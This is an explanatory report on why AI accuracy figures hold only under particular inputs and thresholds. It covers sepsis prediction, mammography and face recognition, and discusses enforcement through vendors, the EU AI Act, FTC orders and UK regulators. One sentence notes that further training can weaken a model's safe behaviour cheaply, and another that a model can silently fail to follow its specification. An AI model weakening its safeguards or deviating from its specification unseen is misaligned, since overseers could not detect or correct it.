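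Refusing an image was probably safer than guessing, but it makes accuracy on the accepted images a poor guide to how well the service works. If the system were right about 95% of the images it accepted (an invented figure), it would give a right answer for only 75% of the images nurses submitted. A report therefore also needs the refusal rate, measured on pictures from ordinary clinics. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, 94.7% of 272,008 mammograms (breast X-rays) had adequate image data, so refusals would be a much smaller problem there than in Thailand.

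### Choosing the threshold on local data

Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported that the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it in 76% to 83% of random pairs. In Michigan it did so in 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

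Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at all four. The researchers also worked out which score, on a scale from 0 to 100, would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site:

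| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Patients without sepsis who were flagged | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 17% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 12% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 6% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 4% | 20.0% |

A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. Part of the difference between the sites may come from the tuning, which gave each one a slightly different model. Even with local thresholds, a flag in Oregon was twice as likely to be right as one in Michigan.

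The last column reflects another condition of use. Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of all sepsis cases the model caught in Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

A report also has to state whether it counts patients or individual scores. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared both ways of counting on 31,951 hospital stays. When only each patient's highest score before sepsis began was counted, the model ranked 86% of random pairs correctly, and 14.5% of its warnings were right. When every score was counted separately, those figures fell to 62% and 4%. The lower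 figures would be more realistic for nurses who respond to every high score.

Even an operator's own past records can poorly represent its current inputs. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that researchers tested on 115,973 past cases from Britain's National Health Service and then ran live at 12 sites. The live data differed enough from the past cases that the researchers had to recalibrate the system's threshold.

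### How many cases does a local test need?

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent trials produce no errors is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no errors can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that a rate is below 1 in 1,000, an operator therefore needs about 3,000 trials without an error. Each error that does occur raises the number:

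| Errors in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 780 | 7,800 |

A good system can easily fail the smallest of these tests. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. An operator should plan a larger test that allows a few errors, and fix its size in advance, because the 95% confidence would no longer hold if the operator kept adding trials until the system passed.

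The formula also assumes independent trials. The 3,914 searches that produced no false positives in the test of Cognitec's algorithm used pictures of 401 people. If searches with pictures of the same person tend to succeed or fail together, the relevant sample size is closer to 401, and the upper limit is about 0.75% instead of 0.08%. For the 60 Black women in the test, the limit is about 5%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of six demographic groups, a tester might need 18,000 people.

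Evaluations of rare events need even more cases. About 3.3% of visits in the 2026 sepsis study involved sepsis, so a hospital that wanted 300 sepsis cases would need records of about 9,200 visits. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers in the United States. Few operators can test on that scale, but a police force or hospital can often test a few hundred cases, which is enough to discover that a threshold is badly wrong.

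### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* uses a labelled sample to choose a cut-off with a known error rate. Suppose a model sorts patients' messages into "emergency", "see a doctor" and "stay at home", and gives each option a probability. The operator takes 99 past messages for which doctors have decided the right option, and notes the probability the model gave that option for each message. The tenth-lowest of these 99 probabilities is, say, 0.15. For each new message, the product then shows every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

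The right option will be among those shown at least 90% of the time. If the new message comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. The product leaves out the right option only when the new message ranks among the lowest ten, which has a 10% chance of happening. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is. With a poor model, the product shows more options, and if it always showed all three, it would meet the guarantee but be useless.

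The 90% is an average over many possible samples. With a sample of only 99 messages, the true figure for one operator could plausibly be from about 83% to 95%. The 90% is also an average over all kinds of message. Suppose one message in ten is vague, and the product shows the right option for 95% of clear messages and 45% of vague ones. The average is 90%. If the share of vague messages later rises to half, the average falls to 70%, even with the same model and cut-off.

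*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed how to restore the guarantee when the operator knows how the inputs have shifted. Vague messages have become five times as common, so the operator counts each vague message in the sample five times and each clear one as five ninths of a message, then chooses the cut-off again. People can estimate the new mix by reading recent messages, without deciding on the right answers.

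This correction assumes that vague messages in the field resemble the vague ones in the sample. In a sample of 99 messages, only about ten would be vague, and the new cut-off would depend heavily on them. If the sample contained no vague messages, weighting could not correct the cut-off. The same limit applies to NIST's face recognition thresholds, which also come from a ranking of past scores.

### Drift and updates

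An operator can watch for *drift*, a gradual change in the inputs or in how well the system handles them. Some signs of drift, such as a change in the share of inputs that the system refuses or flags, are visible without knowing the right answers. If a clinic's software normally refuses 5% of 1,000 images a week, the weekly number will usually vary by chance between about 36 and 64. A week with 80 refusals would be a good reason to check the camera. These counts can miss a change that makes the answers worse but leaves the system's scores looking normal, so somebody also needs to regularly check the answers for a few random cases.

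An AI system needs a new test when its software or the equipment used with it changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that approved mammography systems get regular software updates. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* notes that most studies tested a system at one site with one vendor's machine, so a hospital that replaces its machine may have no test results for the new one.

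Re-testing can take little work. An operator can keep a set of labelled cases, run the old and new versions on them, and look only at the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If 3,000 cases include 60 of these, and the new version is wrong in 40, its error rate is only 0.7 percentage points higher than the old version's. But two equally accurate versions would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time.

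### A trial of the whole procedure

The Swedish mammography trial tested the software, its cut-off and the human procedure together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the first group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the second group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

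Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the group screened with AI and 73.8% in the group screened without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the right result. The main measure was *interval cancers*, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed within about two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction. The trial does not establish one, because its results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. It was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Since interim results had also shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, that is a strong case for the procedure.

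The result applies to that procedure as a whole. According to ecancer, the researchers say the trial was limited to one country, one type of mammography device, one AI system, and radiologists with moderate or high experience. The trial did not test what happens when a hospital sends fewer examinations to a second radiologist or relies on newly qualified ones.

### What a language-model test should list

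Guidance for language models now asks testers to record much of this. In January 2026 NIST published a draft on benchmark tests, AI 800-2, and invited comments on it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It is voluntary, and it is meant for operators as well as vendors and outside testers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the draft. The network's members are nine countries, including the United States and Britain, and the European Union. These are some of the things its guidance tells testers to report:

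| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and host | Hosts may offer the same model with a different context length or precision |
| Sampling settings | They change the answers, which can vary between runs even at a temperature of 0 |
| Reasoning effort | Higher effort generally raises both scores and costs |
| Prompt templates | A prompt that suits one model may work badly with another |
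| Safeguards on or off | Refusals can lower a score |
| Number of attempts, and how they count | A model that solves a task in half of its attempts scores 97% if one success in five is enough |
| Method of marking | A language model that marks answers needs checking against human judgements |
| Uncertainty | A small difference between two scores may be due to chance |

An operator reusing a result should compare each row with its own product, and also check for differences in the system prompt, tools and any further training. It can also rerun part of the benchmark on its own host. The guidance recommends comparing these results with the vendor's published scores and investigating any large difference. This could expose server faults like those that lowered the scores of gpt-oss and Kimi K2.

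The purpose of a test matters as much as its settings. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do will adjust the prompt until the model does well, but one who wants to know how a product will perform should copy its normal conditions. In both cases, the guidance says to adjust the prompt on one set of questions, which it suggests should be 70% to 80% of the total, and to report the score on the rest.

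Listing the settings makes a test repeatable, but to show an operator what would happen at other settings, the tester would have to vary them. Eight settings with two options each have 256 combinations, which is too many for most budgets. Changing one setting at a time takes nine runs and would find the settings that matter most on their own, but it would miss problems that appear only when two settings change together.

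Testers should also report how error rates vary with the inputs. They could give rates for complete requests, requests spread over several messages and requests with a fact missing, each at several confidence cut-offs. The network's guidance asks for prompts and tasks that approximate real use where practical, but it does not require this breakdown or cover how to interpret results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to address the gap between benchmarks and actual use, citing evidence from 14 models and 12 measures of reliability.

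### Do general-purpose models have too many uses to list?

A face recognition system does one job, but people use the same language model to write software, plan holidays and ask about chest pain. In the plan for a pilot programme, NIST (2024) went so far as to argue that this variety of uses makes tests against known right answers "irrelevant for measuring accuracy", and proposed studying models together with the people who use them.

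The objection is a good reason not to expect one complete list from the vendor, but it applies much less to an operator, which usually has a particular use in mind. A company that builds a tool for summarising contracts can collect contracts, have lawyers mark the summaries, and ignore unrelated topics such as holidays. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design tests around their own goals. Such tests require time and expertise that a small firm may not have, and two firms that design their own can't easily compare their results.

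A vendor can describe the conditions its evaluation covers without listing every use, much as a carmaker specifies speeds and weather instead of every journey. It could state the languages, input lengths and numbers of messages it tested. These descriptions would be less reliable than a carmaker's, because a contract and a medical history of the same length may be very different tasks for a model.

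The operator of a general chatbot has the hardest case, because the chatbot has no single use to test. The operator can draw a random sample of real conversations, with its users' permission, and have people mark the answers. That gives an overall error rate without first having to list the chatbot's uses. But if one conversation in 1,000 is about the dose of a medicine, a sample of 3,000 will contain only about three of them. The operator would need to search its logs for such conversations and test them separately, so it has to decide in advance which uses could cause serious harm.

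## Who should be bound by those conditions, and how?

A tester can list the inputs and settings under which a result holds, but can't make an operator follow the list. Police forces, vendors, regulators and campaigners disagree about who should enforce it. Some campaigners think certain uses are unacceptable under any conditions.

### Leave the choice to the operator

The Home Office takes this position on live cameras. Amazon took it too when it advised police to use a 99% threshold but let them ignore the advice. The right balance between misses and false positives depends on the search. A force looking for a missing child can accept many false positives, but a shop whose guards confront customers cannot. The operator also knows the size of its watchlist, holds the logs and can change a setting the same day. The Metropolitan Police raised its live-camera threshold without any law requiring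 it to.

Failing to run a search also has drawbacks. The police inspectorate has urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face recognition and to check each investigation's images against the available databases before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

Critics reply that the operator chooses the threshold while other people bear much of the harm. In the earlier example of 10,000 searches, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 found four more people and added about 2,840 false returns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer dismisses a false return in two minutes and that one false return in 1,000 leads to a wrongful arrest. The force then does about 24 hours of extra work for each additional person found, which is little in a murder case. The change also leads to the arrest of about three innocent people, a harm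 that the force's review time does not include.

### Have the vendor lock the settings

Amazon could have blocked every face comparison below 99% for police customers instead of publishing advice. Such a lock applies to every search and doesn't need an inspector to enforce it. The vendor also understands its score scale better than its customers do, and can correct a bad default for all of them at once. Vendors of language models already lock some settings.

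However, a face recognition vendor does not know what photographs and galleries its customers will use. The National Physical Laboratory's test for Essex Police showed that the same threshold can be acceptable with a short watchlist and too loose with a long one. A police force that loses investigative leads because a vendor has locked the threshold at a strict setting may also buy a competitor's product instead.

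A vendor could build a required procedure into its software instead of a fixed threshold. The software could stay locked until the operator had tested it on local images, or it could raise the threshold automatically as the gallery grew.

### Write the conditions into law

The people whose faces are in a gallery neither buy the software nor choose its settings, so a law may be their only protection. A law can also hold every police force to the same rules. The *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports more specific legislation. It cites research for the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, in which 91% of people thought that all UK police forces should follow the same rules on face recognition, but only 42% thought they did. Gikay (2026), in a response from Brunel University, wants an independent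 body that sets and enforces standards.

A threshold written into a statute would soon be useless, because 0.80 on Cognitec's scale means nothing on another vendor's. Regulators may also lack the expertise to choose a threshold. The ICO concedes that data protection is "not well placed to address technical standards in isolation".

The law could avoid the first problem by limiting the error rate instead of the score, as the College of Policing's guidance for live cameras already does. The law would also have to specify whose error rate it limits, because one group's rate can be higher than the average.

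### Ban some uses

In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, the civil liberties group Statewatch argues for prohibiting face recognition in most cases. Better accuracy would not resolve the ACLU's main objection to Amazon's product, because a government that can identify every person at a protest without error has more power over protesters than one whose cameras often fail. A higher threshold or a sharper photograph does not reduce harm that comes from correct matches.

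The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed live cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. It also reports that crime in the area fell 10.5% compared with the previous year. The arrests are real benefits that would be lost under a ban. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because comparing an area with its own past cannot show that the cameras caused the change.

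Bans can also be easy to evade. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers there had since asked other agencies at least five times to run searches for them.

The civil liberties group Liberty wants legislation to list the purposes for which police may use biometrics, and an independent body to authorise the most intrusive uses. It proposes this middle course in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, its response to the consultation that the Home Office opened in December 2025. The list would determine whether the police may search at all, but they would still need rules on the photographs and thresholds used in the searches it allowed.

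### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these approaches. It bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists. It permits most other face recognition searches but classes them as "high-risk", along with many uses of AI in policing, education and employment.

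The Act calls the vendor a *provider* and the operator a *deployer*. The table lists the main duties for high-risk systems. Three rows are based on the European Commission's online pages *Article 13*, *Article 25* and *Article 26*.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Does it bind inputs or thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Vendor | Supply instructions that state the tested accuracy and any known circumstances that may affect it | Neither, but the instructions can set limits on both |
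| 15 | Vendor | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions | Neither |
| 26 | Operator | Follow the instructions, and use relevant and sufficiently representative input data where it controls them | Inputs directly; thresholds only through the instructions |
| 25 | Operator that rebrands the system, substantially modifies it or gives it a new high-risk purpose | Take on the vendor's duties | Neither directly |

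Under Articles 13 and 26 together, the vendor largely decides how strict the operator's duties are. Suppose the vendor's instructions require at least 60 pixels between the eyes and a threshold of 0.80 or higher. A police force that searches at 0.70 with an image that has 20 pixels between the eyes would then break the law on both counts. If the instructions only recommend good images and a suitable threshold, the same search might break no rule. A vendor may write strict limits because it fears being blamed for errors, or loose ones because it wants to sell to police forces.

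The duty on input data applies only "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over them. Although the police in the shop theft case did not choose the camera, they chose to search with the still, and a court could reasonably count that as control. The Act does not set a minimum image quality, however, so the court would also have to decide how much blur is acceptable.

An operator could become a provider by changing a threshold if the change counts as a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the vendor did not plan for when it assessed the system and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or changes its purpose. Choosing a threshold within the range the vendor assessed would not qualify, but choosing one far below that range might. The European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this question in June 2026, according to *Evolving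 AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

Authorities would notice a breach mainly through records. Operators must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Police must also document every retrospective search and send annual reports to regulators, though they may leave out sensitive operational data. For face recognition searches, the logs must record at least the period of use, the database, the input images that led to a match, and the people who checked the results. That list does not include the threshold or the images that led to no match. An inspector could therefore find a blurred photograph that led to an arrest but might not be able to tell what threshold the police had used.

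Most searches also take place without a judge reviewing them first. Police who search for a particular suspect need authorisation from a judicial or similar authority within 48 hours. They do not need it when they are first trying to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, an exception that would probably cover the search with the shop's still.

None of the four duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier. These are the current dates, mostly from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's guide:

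| High-risk systems | Duties start |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as face recognition, policing, education and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems that were already on the market | When their design changes significantly |

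*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists 11 changes, none of which alters the duties in the first table. A shop that already has a face recognition system could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, because changing the threshold would hardly count as redesigning the system. Data protection law would still apply.

Language models are not high-risk in themselves, but a business that puts a general chatbot to a high-risk use becomes the provider of a new high-risk system, according to the law firm Freshfields. A hospital that turned a chatbot into a tool for sorting emergency patients, for example, would have to test and declare the accuracy of its own configuration, not just repeat the model vendor's benchmark score.

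An operator that only trains a model further generally takes on the model vendor's own duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. The law firm Orrick discusses this test in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The test measures computation rather than change in the model's behaviour, yet further training can weaken a model's safe behaviour with a tiny fraction of that computation.

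### Two American cases

The United States has no equivalent law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer protection agency, can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It has used that power against an operator and a vendor of face recognition.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, operated face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of theft. In its December 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company had built its watchlist partly from poor images, including stills from security cameras and pictures from employees' phones. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or regularly checked it afterwards. The system produced thousands of false matches, and after one of them staff searched an 11-year-old girl.

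Rite Aid could have found the problem in its own records. In less than a week, the system reported the same person entering its shops more than 900 times, at more than 130 locations across the country. Nobody could have made all those visits, and a simple count of alerts per person would have revealed the error. The public first learned the programme's scale from Reuters journalists in 2020.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had piloted the programme in a limited number of shops and ended it before the FTC began investigating. It nevertheless accepted an order that bans it from using face recognition for security for five years. If it uses such a system after that, it must set standards for image quality and must test the system's accuracy under conditions like those in its shops. The order therefore regulates inputs directly. It does not set a threshold, but the tests would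 show the errors at whichever threshold the company chose.

The vendor was IntelliVision, which had advertised its software as among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for these claims. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the complaint, the images came from about 100,000 people. The settlement bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias that it cannot support with competent testing.

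That order covers only what the company tells its customers, not inputs or thresholds. Breaches are fairly easy to notice because anyone can read an advertisement, ask for the evidence, and compare the claim with NIST's independent public results. But a vendor could comply by advertising a true score on sharp photographs while its customers search with blurred ones.

Each FTC order applies only to the company named in it, although other companies may change their practices to avoid a similar case. The FTC regulates businesses, not police forces. Detroit's limits on arrests came instead from Robert Williams's lawsuit.

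### The Bridges judgment

British police first faced a major legal test over live cameras when Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police. Its cameras had been running near Bridges twice in Cardiff, on a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against the force on three points:

- The rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
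- The force's assessment of the risks to people's data was inadequate.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as public bodies must under equality law.

The vendor had refused to reveal details of its training data because they were commercially confidential. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the force, which could not pass its equality duty to anyone else.

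The judgment doesn't set a threshold or a standard for input quality. But it makes it hard to rely on a test run at a different threshold from the one used in the field. Bias can change with the threshold, as it did in the National Physical Laboratory's study of the same vendor's software.

According to Computer Weekly, the government later told a parliamentary committee that the problems in the case had been solved. It argued that national guidance now covers who can go on a watchlist, and that independent testing of the algorithms satisfies the equality duty. But testing only protects people if somebody acts on the results. After a test showed bias in the Police National Database's algorithm, police chiefs kept the higher threshold for only a month.

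A court can also rule only if somebody brings a case. Bridges knew about the cameras because they were in the street, but people whose custody photographs come up wrongly in a retrospective search usually have no way to find out.

### The data regulator's audits

The ICO can audit a police force, order changes and impose fines without waiting for a lawsuit. Data protection law requires police to use personal data accurately and to take steps against bias. These duties can cover both photographs and thresholds, though the law sets no limits for either.

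In August 2026 the ICO reported on audits of five police forces in England and Wales. The forces accepted all 107 recommendations at least in part, according to Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The areas that needed improvement included checks on accuracy and bias, and making sure that images for retrospective searches came only from appropriate sources. The ICO had already advised all forces, in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), to test routinely for discriminatory results, including any caused by the make-up of a watchlist.

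A force can accept a recommendation but carry it out slowly or badly. The ICO would then need to return or issue an order to make it binding.

The regulator may also hear about a problem very late. Ministers learned in October 2024 that the national database's algorithm was biased, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO learned of the bias about a week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* in December 2025. It had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police during those 14 months, and said it was disappointing that they had not told it earlier.

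In Essex, the force found the possible bias through a study it had commissioned. Its last listed deployment before the pause was on 26 August, and the ICO's audit followed in November, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*. In both cases, the operators' side had the evidence before the regulator did. A legal duty to send such results to the regulator would have removed the delay over the national database.

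### The plan for a British statute

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced that it would replace the existing patchwork of rules on face recognition with a specific law. A new watchdog will oversee police use of the technology and could seek a court injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules. Independent testers must check it for bias by age, sex and race. The government will also write a statutory code of practice for the police and a separate one for businesses, including shops.

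The separate code matters because shops and police often film the same public. In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page (2026) argued that any new law should cover private users, especially those who use live cameras. Without such a law, a British retailer in Rite Aid's position would answer mainly to the ICO.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked how national technical standards would emerge, how the rules would be enforced on businesses, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The announcement sets no requirements for thresholds or image quality. The codes may do so later, but the ICO warns that codes of practice are usually not directly enforceable. Regulators generally have to show a breach of the underlying law.

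A code could cover both conditions without naming a score for each algorithm. It could require every force to:

- test its system on the kinds of images it actually searches with;
- keep the false positive rate for the worst-affected group below a set limit, with its current gallery;
- record the threshold and an image quality score for every search.

The records would make breaches much easier to find. Police must already log when they consult, alter or disclose personal data, among other actions, but the ICO's list of the minimum does not mention thresholds. If they were in the log, a simple database query could find every search below the limit. Image quality scores can miss problems such as edited faces, so an inspector would also have to look at a sample of the photographs. If 5% of a force's searches used unsuitable images, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including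 at least one:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Police inspectors have already shown that such checks work. Bot Mutiny reported that their 2026 inspection found custody photographs that forces should have deleted, as well as unsuitable probe images.

### What language model vendors can enforce

A language model vendor that runs its own servers has more control than a face recognition vendor whose software runs on a police computer. But it uses that control mostly to prevent misuse, not errors on poor inputs.

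Vendors set the first rules in their usage policies, which operators must accept to use the service. OpenAI's policies of October 2025, for example, forbade operators to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine and employment without human review. These policies restrict what operators may use a model for, but don't regulate the quality of its inputs or its confidence cut-off. The vendor can scan the prompts and answers that pass through its servers and suspend a customer who asks for forbidden material, but it cannot see whether a doctor read an answer before the patient did.

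Vendors can rely less on trusting operators when they lock settings. Google always blocks certain severe harms, and Moonshot enforces one temperature on its own service when its model is reasoning. Operators cannot break these rules while using the vendor's service, so nobody has to check for breaches. These locks control settings, and the filters also block some harmful inputs, but they don't catch incomplete ones, such as a question from a patient who has left out the most important symptom.

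OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. Under the October 2026 revision, the models are meant to serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and to treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value. An operator can therefore use a system prompt to choose a product's task and tone, but not to remove those boundaries. Where instructions don't cover a situation, the models are supposed to use judgement.

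That could help with incomplete requests if the model decides to ask for the missing fact. It could also make it harder to predict the effect of an unusual instruction. The Model Spec doesn't bind the inputs or the operator's cut-off. It works through training, and a model can fail to follow it without triggering any alarm, so operators and outside testers have to look for failures themselves.

None of these controls covers the confidence cut-off. It is usually set in the operator's own software, which receives the model's answer and shows or withholds it based on the cut-off. The vendor never sees the cut-off and cannot lock it, but a regulator could demand to see it, as could a customer with a strong enough contract.

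### Open weights

The vendor of an open-weight model gives up even the control that comes from running the servers. Some vendors forbid certain uses in their licences, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Others, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, chose a standard licence that lets anyone use and change the model. In either case, the vendor receives no prompts from a copy on somebody else's server and cannot switch that copy off. An operator can remove the filters, change the sampling or train the model further, and the vendor will probably learn of it only if somebody reports it. A licence can support a lawsuit, but in practice it cannot control which inputs and cut-offs an operator uses.

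This freedom lets a hospital run the model on its own computers, keep patients' messages private, and read the token probabilities it needs to set a sound cut-off. The hospital can also keep one version for years, so a vendor's update does not make its test results out of date.

Regulators can still bind the operator. The EU AI Act exempts some open-source systems, but not those put to high-risk uses. The hospital that built an emergency tool on open weights would therefore have the same duties as one that used a commercial service. Enforcement would depend on the hospital's own logs, since no vendor would have a second set.

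Rules could also bind the host. Moonshot already publishes how accurately other companies' servers run its models, which gives operators a reason to avoid the less accurate ones. A vendor could go further and use its trademark to let a host advertise the model under its official name only if the host's copy passed the vendor's tests. The tests would cover the software and numerical precision, but the operator would still choose the prompt, the filters and the cut-off.
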